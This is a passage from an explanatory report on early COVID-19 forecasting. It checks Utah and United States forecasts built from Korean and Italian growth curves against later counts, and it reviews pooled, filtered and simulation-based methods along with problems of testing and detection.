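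The Korean version gave a final total of 3,245 cases, with the epidemic over by the end of May. Its highest daily count was the 169 cases Utah had already reported on 2 April, so in this version the peak had passed. The Italian version gave 9,857 cases and an end in late August. Its copied growth rates put daily cases at 250 on 10 April, which is Utah's 137 cases on 4 April multiplied by the ratio of Italy's 6,557 cases on 21 March to its 3,590 on 15 March.

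Utah's case count passed the Korean version's final total five days after the paper appeared. Gephardt Daily (2020) reported 3,213 cases for 20 April, and the Utah Department of Health's daily bulletin, *Overview of COVID-19 Surveillance* (2020), reported 3,296 for 21 April. The table compares later bulletins with the two fitted curves, calculated from the paper's parameters with 4 March as day 1.

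| Date (2020) | Korean version | Italian version | Utah's reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | 2,900 | 6,570 | 4,828 |
| 31 May | 3,170 | 8,920 | 9,797 |
| 31 August | 3,240 | 9,790 | 52,107 |

Utah's case total was between the two extremes on 1 May, but had passed the higher one by the end of that month. KSL TV's *State Reports 202 New COVID-19 Cases, No New Deaths* (2020) reported a total of 9,999 on 1 June, already more than the Italian version had forecast for the entire epidemic. By the end of August, Utah had 5.3 times as many cases as in the supposed worst case.

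Both versions also got the shape of the curve wrong, with daily cases peaking in the first half of April and then declining. Utah actually averaged about 153 new cases a day in the last ten days of April, 166 in May and 460 from June to August. More testing can explain only part of this increase. Between 31 May and 31 August, the number of people tested tripled, from 213,914 to 659,855, according to the Utah Department of Health, while reported cases rose more than fivefold.

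Qeadan and colleagues described the two versions as best and worst cases if containment measures stayed in place, and warned that the forecast became less robust the further ahead it went. But they thought it reliable for at least the first one to two months of the extrapolation, which began in late April. The Italian curve was too low within about five weeks, and the Korean curve had failed before its extrapolation began.

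### How one Korean count could change the forecast

Copying daily growth rates looks as though it uses a lot of information, one rate for every day. Nearly all of it cancels. Each rate is one Korean count divided by the count before it, so multiplying the rates together leaves only the last count divided by the first:

(K₁/K₀) × (K₂/K₁) × … × (Kₙ/Kₙ₋₁) = Kₙ/K₀

The curves join at Utah's latest daily count, U₀, and South Korea's matching count, K₀. The forecast for n days later is U₀ × Kₙ/K₀, where Kₙ is South Korea's count n days after K₀. An error in U₀ or K₀ therefore affects every day of the forecast.

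On 4 April, the last day of data, Utah had 137 new cases. The matching Korean day was 11 March, with 242. South Korea reported 2,403 more cases over the next 24 days, and Utah's total so far was 1,567 by the paper's counts. The forecast for 28 April is therefore

1,567 + (137/242) × 2,403 = 2,927

Had the data ended one day earlier, the matching counts would have been 128 in Utah and 35 in South Korea. The later Korean cases would have come to 2,645, and the forecast for the same date would have been

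1,430 + (128/35) × 2,645 = 11,103

That is nearly four times as many cases. The "best case" for late April would have exceeded the Italian version's total for the whole epidemic.

The paper's figure of 35 new South Korean cases on 10 March is too low. KCDC's bulletin gives 131. This discrepancy also comes from the hour at which a day's count ended. The total was 7,478 at 4 pm on 9 March, according to Cho, in *96 Additional COVID-19 Cases... Total 7,478 Patients (Update)*, and had risen by 35 to 7,513 at midnight. Until then the paper's series had used the afternoon totals. Its figure of 165 for 9 March is 7,478 minus the previous afternoon's total of 7,313, which Choi reported in *COVID-19 Cases Increase by 179... Total Domestic Cases Reach 7,313 (Update)*. From 10 March officials announced new cases only once a day, in the morning, according to China Daily's *Virus slowdown delivers relief*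 (2020). The series switched to the midnight totals that day, so its entry for 10 March covers only the eight hours from 4 pm to midnight on 9 March.

With the correct count of 131, the forecast from 3 April falls from 11,103 to about 4,000. That is still well above 2,927, because ordinary daily variation remains. To deal with both the count error and the daily variation, the forecaster replaces U₀ with the average of the last seven days in Utah and K₀ with the average of the matching seven days in South Korea. The rest of the calculation stays the same.

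| Last day of data | New cases in Utah | New cases in South Korea 24 days earlier | Forecast total for 28 April | Forecast with seven-day averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 92 | 448 | 1,674 | 1,586 |
| 1 April | 99 | 272 | 2,168 | 1,706 |
| 2 April | 169 | 165 | 4,047 | 1,977 |
| 3 April | 128 | 35 | 11,103 | 2,344 |
| 4 April | 137 | 242 | 2,927 | 2,498 |

The last two forecasts now differ by less than 7%, even with the faulty 35 left in, but the averaged forecasts were further off than the original forecast of 2,927. Utah's total on 28 April was about 4,370, judging by the bulletins for 21 April and 1 May.

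The forecast calculated from averages rises every day, by more than half in four days, a trend that was hidden in the daily counts. Utah's weekly count grew from 689 to 827 over this period, while South Korea's count for the matching weeks fell from 3,891 to 2,134. Utah's cases were diverging from South Korea's by 4 April, twelve days before the paper came out. A forecaster who recalculated the averaged version each day would have seen that South Korea was no longer a suitable reference.

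The Italian version was less fragile because Italy's counts were in the thousands and had no comparable gap. Joining the curves on 4 April gives 5,379 cases by 24 April, and joining on 3 April gives 5,217. But joining on 2 April, when Utah reported its 169 cases, gives 8,400, so one high day in the target can distort the forecast as much as a bad day in the reference country.

The forecast is just as sensitive to the lag. In the paper's table of daily counts, Utah's unbroken run of new cases starts on 10 March, with a single case, not on 11 March. Under the paper's rule, the lag behind South Korea should therefore have been 23 days. The matching day for 4 April would then have been 12 March, when South Korea had 114 new cases instead of 242, and the forecast would have been 4,318 by 27 April. That is very close to what Utah reported, but only because the Korean count halved overnight. With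 seven-day averages, the same one-day change in the lag moves the forecast from 2,498 to 2,761.

*Cross-Country Learning for National Infectious Disease Forecasting Using European Data* (Komodromos, Malialis and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that uses no data from other countries and assumes every coming day will equal the average of the past week. For Utah on 4 April, this baseline gave 118 cases a day and a total of 4,402 by 28 April. That total was within about 1% of the outcome, far closer than the forecasts that copied Korean or Italian growth rates. The accuracy was partly luck, because Utah's daily count changed little that month, and by the end of August the same assumption gives only about 19,000 cases.

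### Using many curves instead of one

Later researchers still forecast by copying what happened next elsewhere, but they stopped relying on a single country. In *Learning from the past*, Morel, Morel and Alvarez (2023) built a library of 27,418 stretches of epidemic curve, each 56 days long, from 61 countries and regions. They first removed noise and weekly reporting patterns because they considered raw daily counts unsuitable for forecasting. They also rescaled each stretch so that its first 28 days averaged 1 and they could compare large and small countries.

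Their program takes the target's last 28 days and finds the 121 stretches whose first 28 days are most similar, giving more weight to recent days. It then multiplies what followed in each stretch by the ratio of the target's latest value to the stretch's value on day 28. This is the ratio U₀/K₀ from the Utah calculation, but with smoothed values. The forecast for each day is the median of the 121 results, so one strange count or one unusual country has little influence.

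This also removes the need for a day zero, because the program matches the recent shape of the curve regardless of when the epidemic started. But similar curves may still develop differently afterwards. In May 2022, the closest matches for France, Britain and the United States included stretches from Romania, Hungary and Italy where cases then shot up with the omicron variant. Morel and colleagues found that errors in the fourth week could exceed 25% even in favourable examples.

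Komodromos and colleagues tested whether data from other countries improve forecasts. They trained models to forecast cases in Cyprus seven days ahead, first on Cypriot cases alone and then on data from across Europe. With two weeks of recent data as input, adding the European data reduced one model's average error from 27.4% to 24.5% and another's from 32.4% to 24.1%. The gain was modest, and the models had long records to learn from, including several waves.

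Nobody had such records in March 2020. The library of Morel and colleagues begins 150 days into the epidemic and leaves out stretches that average fewer than 1,000 cases a day, so either rule would have excluded South Korea's first wave. Murph, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic method of analogues for emerging infectious disease forecasting*, replaced the missing history with simulated outbreaks. They generated epidemics with reproduction numbers from about 1.1 to 19.2, joined some into multi-wave epidemics, added noise, and matched real American curves to the results. On state-level cases from August 2020 to March 2023, their method had a lower average error than 78% of the models that teams had submitted to a shared American forecasting project. They acknowledged that they had an advantage over those teams because they developed the method already knowing how the pandemic had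 gone.

Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, took this further by training models on simulated outbreaks and real data from other diseases, without any COVID-19 data. When the models forecast cases in American states one to four weeks ahead, their average error was 7% to 22% lower than that of a baseline that projects the latest level forward. The best results came from combining real and simulated outbreaks and forecasting each variant of the virus separately, which requires variant data that did not exist when Utah's forecasters had only one Korean wave and one Italian wave to copy.

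## Combining another country's curve with American data

A forecaster who applies another country's growth rates to the latest local count ignores all earlier local data. By 26 March 2020, that meant ignoring more than three weeks of steep American growth. Johns Hopkins had counted 83,836 American cases by then, according to *Estimation of COVID-19 spread curves integrating global data and borrowing information* (Lee, Lei and Mallick, 2020). A statistical model from late March started with one reference country's curve and used each day's American count to adjust the forecast away from it. The model covered eight countries (China, South Korea, Italy, France, Iran, Germany, Spain and the United States) and counted days in each from the first day with at least 100 cases.

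### The eight-country model

The model splits the logarithm of a country's total into parts:

log N(t) = β × log(p) + f(t) + g(t) + error

N(t) is the country's cumulative reported cases on day t, and p is its population in millions. The curve f(t) is the same for all eight countries, and g(t) is the country's deviation from it. Because the model uses logarithms, adding a term multiplies the number of cases. A deviation of 0.7 means about twice as many cases as the rest of the formula gives.

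Both f and g are smoothing splines, flexible curves that have to stay close to the data without bending too much. A computer finds such a curve by making this sum as small as possible:

(squared gaps between data and curve) + λ × (squared curvature)

The number λ controls how strongly the fit penalizes bends in the curve. A very high λ produces a straight line, which on a logarithmic scale means steady exponential growth, while a very low λ lets the curve follow every fluctuation caused by late reports and low weekend counts. The forecasters used the value of λ that made the observed counts most probable.

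A spline has no built-in upper limit, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess a final size, as they would with a logistic curve. But a cubic spline like f continues in a straight line past the last data point, so it can't predict a bend. Data from the reference country's later days show how the shared curve might bend.

β measures how strongly case counts rise with population. If β is 0, population makes no difference, and if it is 1, a country with twice the people has twice the cases. The estimate was 0.34, so doubling the population raises the expected count by only 27%. The United States had 6.4 times South Korea's population, which implies 6.4^0.34, or about 1.9, times as many cases. South Korea had 9,037 cases on 24 March, so the American estimate is about 17,000, compared with 58,000 if β were 1.

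This estimate of β is weak because six of the eight countries had between about 47 and 84 million people, so it depends heavily on the other two, China and the United States. The population term also fits poorly with the choice of day zero, because it multiplies the whole curve, including the first day, when every country had roughly 100 cases regardless of its size. The deviations g have to correct for this mismatch.

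### How American counts overrule the reference country

The forecasters combined the two countries' data with a Kalman filter, a method for tracking something through noisy measurements. They first ran it through the reference country's data, forwards and then backwards, so that the estimate for each day drew on the whole series. The result was an expected American curve with a band of uncertainty around it. They then fed in the American counts one day at a time. For each day, the filter produces a prediction from the level and slope reached so far, then corrects it by a fraction of the error:

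new estimate = prediction + G × (count − prediction)

G = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction and R is the variance of the noise in a single count, both on the logarithmic scale. When the prediction is uncertain and the count is reliable, G is close to 1 and the combined estimate is close to the count.

Suppose the prediction from the reference country's curve is 50,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, and the actual count is 80,000, with a standard deviation of 0.1. G is then 0.16/0.17, or 0.94, and the new estimate is about 77,800. After one day of data, the estimate of cases so far depends almost entirely on the actual count rather than on the reference country's curve.

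The growth rate takes longer to correct, because a correction requires several days of errors in the same direction. American counts cannot correct the forecast of a slowdown before it happens. The predicted bend in the curve, which is what forecasters most wanted to know, therefore still depends mostly on the reference country.

After 26 March the filter had no new American counts to correct its predictions, so the uncertainty band widened as the forecast continued. South Korea had passed 100 cases 11 days before the United States, so its data up to 26 March could extend the American forecast only to about 6 April.

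### Three forecasts and their outcomes

The forecasters ran the model with Italy, South Korea and China in turn as the reference country. The actual count for 6 April comes from an essay published by the Hoover Institution (2020), and the count for 4 April is the Johns Hopkins figure that Baek reported.

| Reference country | Forecast from data to 26 March | Reported American total |
|---|---|---|
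| Italy | over 300,000 around 4 April | 300,915 on the afternoon of 4 April |
| South Korea | over 200,000 around 6 April | 336,776 on the morning of 6 April |
| China | over 150,000 around 11 April | already above 336,776 five days earlier |

The Italian version was almost exactly right. The Korean version was about 40% too low, and the American total passed 200,000 around 1 April, five days earlier than it forecast. The Chinese version was the least accurate. At the early April pace of about 30,000 new cases a day, the American total would have reached about 490,000 on 11 April, more than three times the forecast.

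Combining the two countries' data made the Italian version more accurate than simpler forecasts from the same date. The American total had grown by 26% a day from 22 to 26 March, and nine more days at that rate would have given about 660,000 cases on 4 April. Italy's total had grown by 12% a day between 14 and 26 March, and applying that rate to the American count gives about 230,000. The first estimate was too high because the American data contained too little of the coming slowdown, and the second was too low because Italy's growth rate was too slow for the United States. The model's forecast of 300,000 was between the two and close to the actual total. But this was only one forecast over nine days, and the one-day forecast was less impressive, allowing for as many as 108,595 cases on 27 March, when the total had just passed 100,000.

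The same comparison for South Korea shows how far the American data moved the forecast. South Korea had 8,162 cases on 15 March, which corresponds to 26 March in the United States, and about 9,250 eleven days later. Applying the same growth to the American count gives about 95,000 cases on 6 April. The model forecast 200,000, which is more than half of the way from 95,000 to the actual count on a logarithmic scale, but still too low.

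### The built-in warning

The model also made it possible to check whether the reference country was a suitable choice. It gave each prediction a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual count 19 times out of 20. A single American count outside the range would mean little, but with South Korea or China as the reference country, American counts were already well above the range by 26 March. The forecasters concluded that neither country was a good guide and that the United States would fare much worse than both.

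This check was useful but came late. On 26 March the United States had more than five times as many cases as South Korea had at the same stage, even after adjustment for population. That difference was visible in the totals without a Kalman filter, and the two growth rates had diverged by 17 March. A forecaster could have run the same check every day from early March, although the intervals would have been wider with so few counts.

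Italy passed the check only by comparison. Most of the American counts fell inside the Italian 95% intervals, but nearly all should have. The intervals were also probably too narrow, because the forecasters treated β and the other estimated settings as exact. They presented the narrow intervals as an advantage of using a reference country, but narrow intervals are an advantage only if the reference country is a good one.

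Two countries' curves can match closely up to the forecast date and still diverge afterward. The forecasters made their projection based on Italy conditional on American policies having effects similar to Italy's. In Utah, the actual total exceeded that forecast within about five weeks.

### Pooling 40 countries

Lee and colleagues avoided choosing a single reference country by fitting curves to 40 countries at once, with data up to 14 May 2020. They used the Richards curve, a generalised form of the logistic curve:

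C(t) = K × [1 + ξ × e^(−r(t − m))]^(−1/ξ)

K is the final size, r controls the growth rate, m sets the timing, and ξ makes the curve lopsided. When ξ equals 1, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic curve.

Someone who fits each country separately gets wild estimates of K for countries whose curves have not yet bent. Fitting one curve to everyone would ignore the real differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise, in which every country has its own K, r and m but these values vary around an average. In its simplest form, the estimate for one country is

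average + w × (country's own estimate − average)

w = B / (B + S)

where B is the variance between countries and S is the variance of the error in the country's own estimate. This has the same form as Lovallo and Kahneman's correction for a forecaster's guess, with w in place of ρ. By May, South Korea's curve had long since flattened, so its own data determined K well and w was close to 1. A country in the middle of exponential growth has a large S and borrows more from the average.

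To test whether pooling helped, the researchers hid the last 2 to 28 days of data from the models and forecast them. Models that pooled countries' data had lower errors than models fitted to each country separately, however many days were hidden, and the advantage tended to grow as more days were hidden. Adding 45 facts about each country, such as its testing, air pollution and distance from China, made little difference. Because there were more facts than countries, the model had to shrink most of their effects towards zero.

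Large epidemics affected the test's result more than small ones, because the test averaged squared errors in the number of cases. The United States had 1,417,774 cases on 14 May, more than five times as many as Russia, which had the second most. A 5% error in the American total would be about 71,000 cases, and its square would be about forty times the square of South Korea's entire total of about 11,000. So the improvement could have come mostly from a few countries.

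Lee and colleagues forecast a final total of 1,760,569 cases for the United States. They expected the epidemic to be 90% complete by 30 May, 99% by 16 July and 99.99% by 15 October. Pooling did not force the American curve to match the average one, which ended at 145,497 cases. But the forecast was still too low. It allowed for only 24% more American cases after 14 May, and the total passed two million in June. During the omicron wave, California alone reported 852,280 cases in one week, according to Murph and colleagues, which is nearly half the forecast for the whole country's epidemic.

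Pooling could not fix this problem because all 40 curves were Richards curves, which rise once and level off, so each could describe only a single wave. *Long-term forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic* makes the same objection using the Brazilian states of São Paulo and Ceará. Its Richards curves followed the reported cases closely and gave São Paulo a final total of 2,276,152. The paper called such estimates mathematically correct but highly unrealistic, because nothing guarantees that an epidemic will keep following the curve after the data end.

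Lee and colleagues warned that forecasts made early in an epidemic can be premature, and that new information about social distancing or treatment would change theirs. But they forecast dates for levels of completeness given to four decimal places, which suggests more confidence than their warning does.

### A pooled forecast from March, checked later

*Predictive accuracy of a hierarchical logistic model of cumulative SARS-CoV-2 case growth* (Kriston, 2020) provides a stricter test by scoring forecasts that Kriston had published at the beginning of April 2020. The model covered 251 countries and regions, with data up to 29 March. It used the curve that Qeadan and colleagues had fitted in Utah, added a parameter for asymmetry, and partially pooled the parameters across regions.

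Kriston measured each error as the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and actual totals. The American errors, converted to percentages, were as follows.

| Date (2020) | Time since the last data | Model's American total compared with the reported one |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March | none | 36% too low |
| 12 April | two weeks | 40% too high |
| 29 April | one month | 104% too high |
| 29 May | two months | 49% too high |

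On the last day of data, the pooled model's fitted curve was more than a third below the actual American count, yet two weeks later it was well above it. The model had the wrong level and predicted too much further growth. In late May the actual total was growing faster than the forecast and had begun to catch up, so the smaller error then does not show that the model had improved.

Across all regions, the median error was below 20% at each of the three forecast dates, but the average absolute error was 109% after two weeks and 425% after two months because a minority of forecasts were very inaccurate. Bangladesh had more than 400 times as many cases on 29 May as the model forecast. Kriston described the two-week accuracy as very high in nearly all regions, which fits the median much better than the average.

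Kriston traced these failures partly to pooling, which moves each region's estimate towards the group average. This improves forecasts for typical regions but worsens them for unusual ones. The model assumed that control measures would have similar timing and effects everywhere. It overestimated cases in Austria and Switzerland, which had controlled their first waves very successfully, and underestimated them in countries such as India and Qatar, where growth barely slowed. Forecasts were more accurate for regions with longer records and more past growth.

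Kriston suggested basing a local forecast on data from comparable regions. The forecaster must still choose reference countries, but can choose several instead of one. South Korea could be among them without determining the American forecast by itself.

### Pooling the slowdown

In *Panel forecasts of country-level Covid-19 infections*, the economists Liu, Moon and Schorfheide (2021) approached the same problem by modelling the growth rate of active infections, which, unlike cumulative cases, can fall as patients recover. They assumed that each country's growth rate fluctuates around a line that slopes downward and can change slope once. Their model estimates how these slopes vary across countries and uses that distribution as the starting point for each country's forecast.

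A simplified version without the fluctuations or the change in slope shows why the slopes matter. If growth starts at rate r and falls by c every day, active infections after t days are

I(t) = I(0) × e^(rt − ct²/2)

If the growth rate of daily cases starts at r and falls by c each day, cases peak when it reaches zero, after r/c days. With r at 0.30 and c at 0.010, they peak on day 30 at 90 times their starting number. With c at 0.008, the peak comes about a week later and is three times as high. Early data from one country can hardly distinguish these two slopes, so evidence from countries where growth has already slowed is valuable. Liu and colleagues found some evidence that data from places with early outbreaks could improve forecasts for places with later ones.

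A straight-line trend may still be too simple. Chronopoulos, Chrysikou and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Network Estimation in Panel Data Models*, used neural networks to forecast new cases in the G7, which includes the United States and Italy but not South Korea. Their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those from linear pooled models and from nonlinear models of a single country. National lockdown policies also helped to predict new cases. A model that uses only case curves cannot account for those policies until they affect case numbers.

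### Libraries of simulated outbreaks

All these methods need countries that are far enough ahead. The simulated outbreaks that Murph and colleagues used instead came mainly from the SIR model, which divides people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered (R), each as a share of the population:

new infections = b × S × I

recoveries = γ × I

The number b sets how easily the disease spreads, and γ sets how quickly people recover.

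The program compares the target's last five weeks with 18,387 simulated stretches, matching week-to-week changes rather than totals. It then takes the median of what followed in the 4,422 closest stretches, almost a quarter of the library. The method of Morel and colleagues, which used real epidemics, kept less than half a percent of its library. The simulated version is therefore closer to a broad average of epidemics moving in roughly the same direction than to a search for the one most like that of the United States.

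Murph and colleagues chose these settings by testing the method on other simulated outbreaks, because a new disease would offer no real ones to test it on. When they compared it with models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the shared American forecasting project, it beat at least half of the ten strongest. It did worse if the comparison stopped before October 2020, because it had missed a dip in cases. The method needs about 11 weeks of data before it can use its own errors to set the width of its intervals. Until then, the forecaster has to set the width by judgement or from more simulations.

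The same approach can also be used to weight competing forecasts. Murph, Beesley and colleagues (2026), in *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting*, combined nine simple forecasting models, including the simulated analogues. They trained a separate program, using only simulated outbreaks, to weight the nine models based on features of the recent curve. They tested the combination on 11 sets of real data, two of them on COVID-19, covering 56 American states and territories and 193 places worldwide. Its average absolute error was 12% lower than that of a plain average of the nine forecasts.

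This result is notable because elaborate weights often perform worse than a plain average. The program gave roughly equal weights about 40% of the time, and unequal weights when there was reason to favour particular models. A forecaster who rates Italy at 6 and South Korea at 2 also sets unequal weights, but has no record showing when such ratings improve a forecast.

Simulations may resemble a new epidemic better than real outbreaks of other diseases. Osthus and colleagues had about two million training examples from real respiratory diseases and nine million from simulations. Models trained only on simulations forecast COVID-19 better than models trained only on the real examples, even with equal numbers of examples. To find out why, they trained a classifier to tell simulated curves from real ones, without using COVID-19 data. It then classified more than 90% of 6,885 stretches of COVID-19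 case data as simulated, apparently because the other diseases' curves covered a different range of shapes.

They also found that tracking virus variants separately helped most when a wave was about to fall or already falling. At the peak of the first omicron wave in New Mexico, models that used only total cases forecast a plateau or a mild decline, while those that used variants correctly forecast a steep drop. But health agencies reported variants too slowly for anyone to have made those forecasts at the time. The best models without variant data still beat the Forecast Hub's combined forecast from July 2020 to December 2021, though Osthus and colleagues used corrected case data, while the Hub's teams had only the figures available when they made each forecast. The simulator was also built after the pandemic began, so knowledge of COVID-19 may have influenced its design.

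Other groups have built much larger collections. *Pre-training Epidemic Time Series Forecasters with Compartmental Prototypes* (2025) generated millions of simulated epidemics from 12 kinds of population group, such as susceptible and recovered people, and more than 20 ways of moving between them. Its forecaster had lower errors than the alternatives, even on data it had not been specifically trained on. *Reservoir* (2026) describes a simulated dataset used to train Mantis, a general forecaster of infectious diseases that public health agencies in several countries now use to help track outbreaks.

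Real data from neighbouring countries still help. *Chronos-2* (2026) tested its general-purpose forecasting model on respiratory illness in Europe. Forecasting the countries jointly gave better results than using each country's history alone. These illnesses were familiar and had established reporting systems, which made them much easier to forecast than the first weeks of COVID-19.

There is still little evidence that such models work outside the places where they were trained. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026) points out that researchers usually train and test them on the same locations. Good test scores therefore do not show whether a model trained in one region would work in another where people seek medical care differently or health authorities count cases by different rules.

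## Correcting for testing and reporting

By about 9 March 2020, South Korea had run nearly a hundred times as many tests per person as the United States, so the two countries' case curves were not directly comparable. To compare them, a forecaster needs to know each country's detection fraction (the share of infections that become reported cases) and whether it was changing.

Leaving aside the delay between infection and report,

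new reported cases = detection fraction × new infections

Because the two terms on the right multiply, their growth rates add:

growth rate of reported cases = growth rate of infections + growth rate of detection fraction

If a country always detects one infection in twenty, its case count is far too low but its growth rate is correct. Forecasts that copy percentage growth can therefore still be accurate when undercounting is steady. Choosing day zero is harder when countries detect different shares of their infections. If South Korea found half its infections and the United States a tenth, the 100th reported case would come at 200 infections in South Korea and at 1,000 in the United States. At a doubling time of 2.8 days, this difference alone would shift the lag by six or seven days.

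Changes in detection cause larger errors. Suppose infections double every five days, but wider testing makes reported cases double every three. The growth rates are 0.139 and 0.231 a day, so the fraction of infections detected grows at 0.092 a day and doubles every 7.5 days. In the table, testing expands until day 15 and then stops expanding.

| | Day 0 | Day 15 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New infections | 1,000 | 8,000 | 64,000 |
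| Detection fraction | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| New reported cases | 50 | 1,600 | 12,800 |

A forecaster who extended the growth of the first 15 days would predict 51,200 new cases on day 30, four times too many. Using the Korean serial interval of about four days, the same forecaster would estimate R at 2.5 instead of 1.7. After day 15, the doubling time of reported cases lengthens from three days to five, so the epidemic would seem to have started slowing, as South Korea's did, although infections were growing at the same rate as before.

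### Testing in the two countries

*Predicting Whom to Test is More Important Than More Tests* (Rodriguez, 2020) reports that South Korea tested up to 13,000 to 15,000 people a day from the end of February to the end of March. At the peak, there were about 15 tests for each new case, a test positivity of about 7%. By late March, new cases had fallen to about 100 a day and positivity was below 1%. A cut in testing therefore can't explain the bend in the Korean curve. Positivity probably fell partly because officials had finished testing the Shincheonji congregation, where infection was common.

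The test kits that the CDC began sending to state laboratories on 5 February were faulty. Each kit tested for three stretches of the virus's genetic material, called N1, N2 and N3. Within days, laboratories reported that the tests for N1 and N3 were giving positive signals in samples that contained no virus.

In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, CDC scientists Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) later traced the two faults to different causes. Synthetic genetic material had contaminated N1 while the bulk supplies were in a research laboratory for quality checks. N3 had a design flaw that let its components stick to each other and produce a signal by themselves. When the scientists ran an original kit on virus-free samples, N3 gave a false signal 97% of the time and N1 2%. The instructions classed a sample with one or two positive signals out of three as inconclusive,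 so a faulty N3 could stop a laboratory from clearing a healthy patient.

The CDC's first COVID-19 test kit failed, but the agency had a working one by late February. *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services, lists weaknesses that may have contributed to the failure. The laboratory in charge had few resources and no policies or procedures for developing a test kit, and the CDC had no agency-wide system for managing laboratory quality.

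Even with working kits, testing would have missed most of the early spread. Until 27 February, American criteria limited testing to close contacts of confirmed cases and recent travellers to China, according to *Estimating unobserved SARS-CoV-2 infections in the United States* (Perkins, Cavany and colleagues, 2020). Anyone who had caught the virus from an undiagnosed traveller did not qualify.

The positivity rate did not show this at first. Around 9 March, the United States had roughly 550 cases from 13,953 tests, or 4%, about the same as South Korea's 3.6% (7,513 cases from 210,144 tests). The American figures are rough because they come from different trackers. But positivity also depends on who gets tested, and a country that tests mainly travellers and their contacts can have low positivity while the virus spreads among everyone else.

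*Substantial underestimation of SARS-CoV-2 infection in the United States* (Wu, Mertens and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 18 April the country had run 11 tests per 1,000 people and confirmed 2 cases per 1,000, a positivity of nearly 20%. Since 9 March, tests had increased about 260-fold and cases about 1,300-fold, so positivity had risen about fivefold. If wider testing alone had caused the rise in cases, positivity should have stayed level or fallen as laboratories reached people at lower risk. Doctors were still giving priority to hospital patients, which raises positivity, but an increase this large strongly suggests that infections were growing faster than testing.

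Tests per person can also mislead. On 23 March, Michigan Public's *Surgeon General Tells U.S.: 'This Week It's Going To Get Bad'* reported that New York was testing 16,000 people a day, which Governor Andrew Cuomo said was more per person than South Korea. New York's rate was in fact almost three times South Korea's, but its epidemic was far larger. By 28 March the state was running 23,000 tests a day and finding about 5,000 cases, or fewer than five tests per new case. Rodriguez calculated that it would need about 75,000 tests a day to match South Korea's ratio of tests to new cases.

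### How much of the American epidemic was hidden

Perkins and colleagues used simulations to estimate how many infections had gone undetected. They started with the 153 known cases in people who had caught the virus abroad, added a number of undetected ones, and simulated how the virus would spread from them. They kept the settings under which local transmission caused about 39 deaths by 12 March, matching the actual number. They then compared the simulated infections with reported cases to estimate the fraction of infections detected each day.

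Perkins and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in March 2020 and published a revised one in August. The figures below are medians and cover only infections acquired in the United States, and the detection figures cover only those with symptoms.

| | March version | August version |
|---|---|---|
| Infections by 12 March (95% interval) | 22,876 (7,451 to 53,044) | 108,689 (1,023 to 14,182,310) |
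| Lowest detection fraction | 3.3% on 21 February | 1.5% on 24 February |
| Period of low detection | 29 days below 20% | 31 days below 10% |
| Detection fraction on 12 March | 77% | 18% |

The March version is the source of the often-quoted finding that the United States detected fewer than 20% of these infections for about a month. The August version lowered the share to fewer than 10%, though its interval for the length of the period runs from 0 to 42 days.

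Both versions used the same American deaths and imported cases, but their results differed because of figures taken from other places. The March version used an R from Singapore, while the August version used an average from several studies, 2.7, and let it vary from 1.6 to 3.9. The August version also assumed that 43% of infections cause no symptoms, up from 18%. The resulting interval is so wide that its lower end, 1,023 infections, is below the 1,514 local cases already reported.

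The two versions give similar estimates of how fast detection was improving. Between its low point and 12 March, the detection fraction grew by about 0.16 a day in the March version and 0.14 in the August one. Reported cases were growing by roughly 0.30 a day in early March, so wider testing would account for about half of that growth. This split is rough because the daily estimates are very uncertain.

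Experts surveyed on 16 and 17 March reached a similar conclusion. A copy of the results, *March 19, expert prediction survey*, reports that 18 of them thought 12% of American infections had been reported by 15 March, with an 80% interval of 4% to 34%. The summary converts this to between 10,329 and 87,800 undiagnosed infections, but those numbers are the 3,512 reported cases divided by 34% and by 4%, so they include diagnosed cases. The central estimate of 12% implies about 29,000 infections in total.

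The experts' 12% understates the share of infections that would eventually be detected, because some of the missing infections were too recent to have been reported. People took about five days to develop symptoms after infection, and Perkins and colleagues put the average delay from symptoms to report at six days. If infections double every five days, a country that eventually detects every infection will have reported only about 22% of those that have occurred by any given day.

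McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed experts for *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*. From early March to late April, the experts' median estimates of the share of infections detected stayed between 6% and 16%. These estimates matched the computer models of the time, but the agreement is weak confirmation because the experts may have relied on those models. Three of four models fitted in early 2021 estimated many more infections, and some implied that as few as 0.1% had been detected.

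For the period up to 18 April, Wu and colleagues instead estimated how likely people with and without serious symptoms were to be tested, and how often the test missed an infection. They estimated 6.45 million infections against 721,245 reported cases, or about nine infections for every reported case, though the true ratio could have been anywhere from 3 to 20. They attributed roughly 85% of the gap to infected people not being tested and the rest to false negatives.

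A method that used no coronavirus tests gave an even larger estimate of the epidemic. Silverman, Hupert and Washburne (2020), in *Using influenza surveillance networks to estimate state-specific prevalence of SARS-CoV-2*, measured the March surge in visits to doctors for flu-like illness that was not flu. If a third of infected people sought care, the surge implied more than 8.7 million new infections in the three weeks from 8 March, when the country had reported little more than 100,000 cases. If two-thirds sought care, the estimate would be half as large. Nobody knew the true share, and fear of the virus could have made people more or less likely to see a doctor.

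Detection improved later. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys* estimates that tests had confirmed 43% of American infections by March 2021. Reported cases therefore greatly understate the size of the spring 2020 wave relative to later waves. Estimates of total infections still differed after a year of data. That study estimated that 19.7% of Americans had been infected by 7 March 2021, while *Reconstructing the course of the COVID-19 epidemic over 2020* puts the share at 28% two months earlier.

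### Korean antibody surveys

Many people assumed that South Korea had found nearly all its infections. Antibody surveys can test this assumption because they detect signs of past infection in the blood of people who may never have had a diagnostic test.

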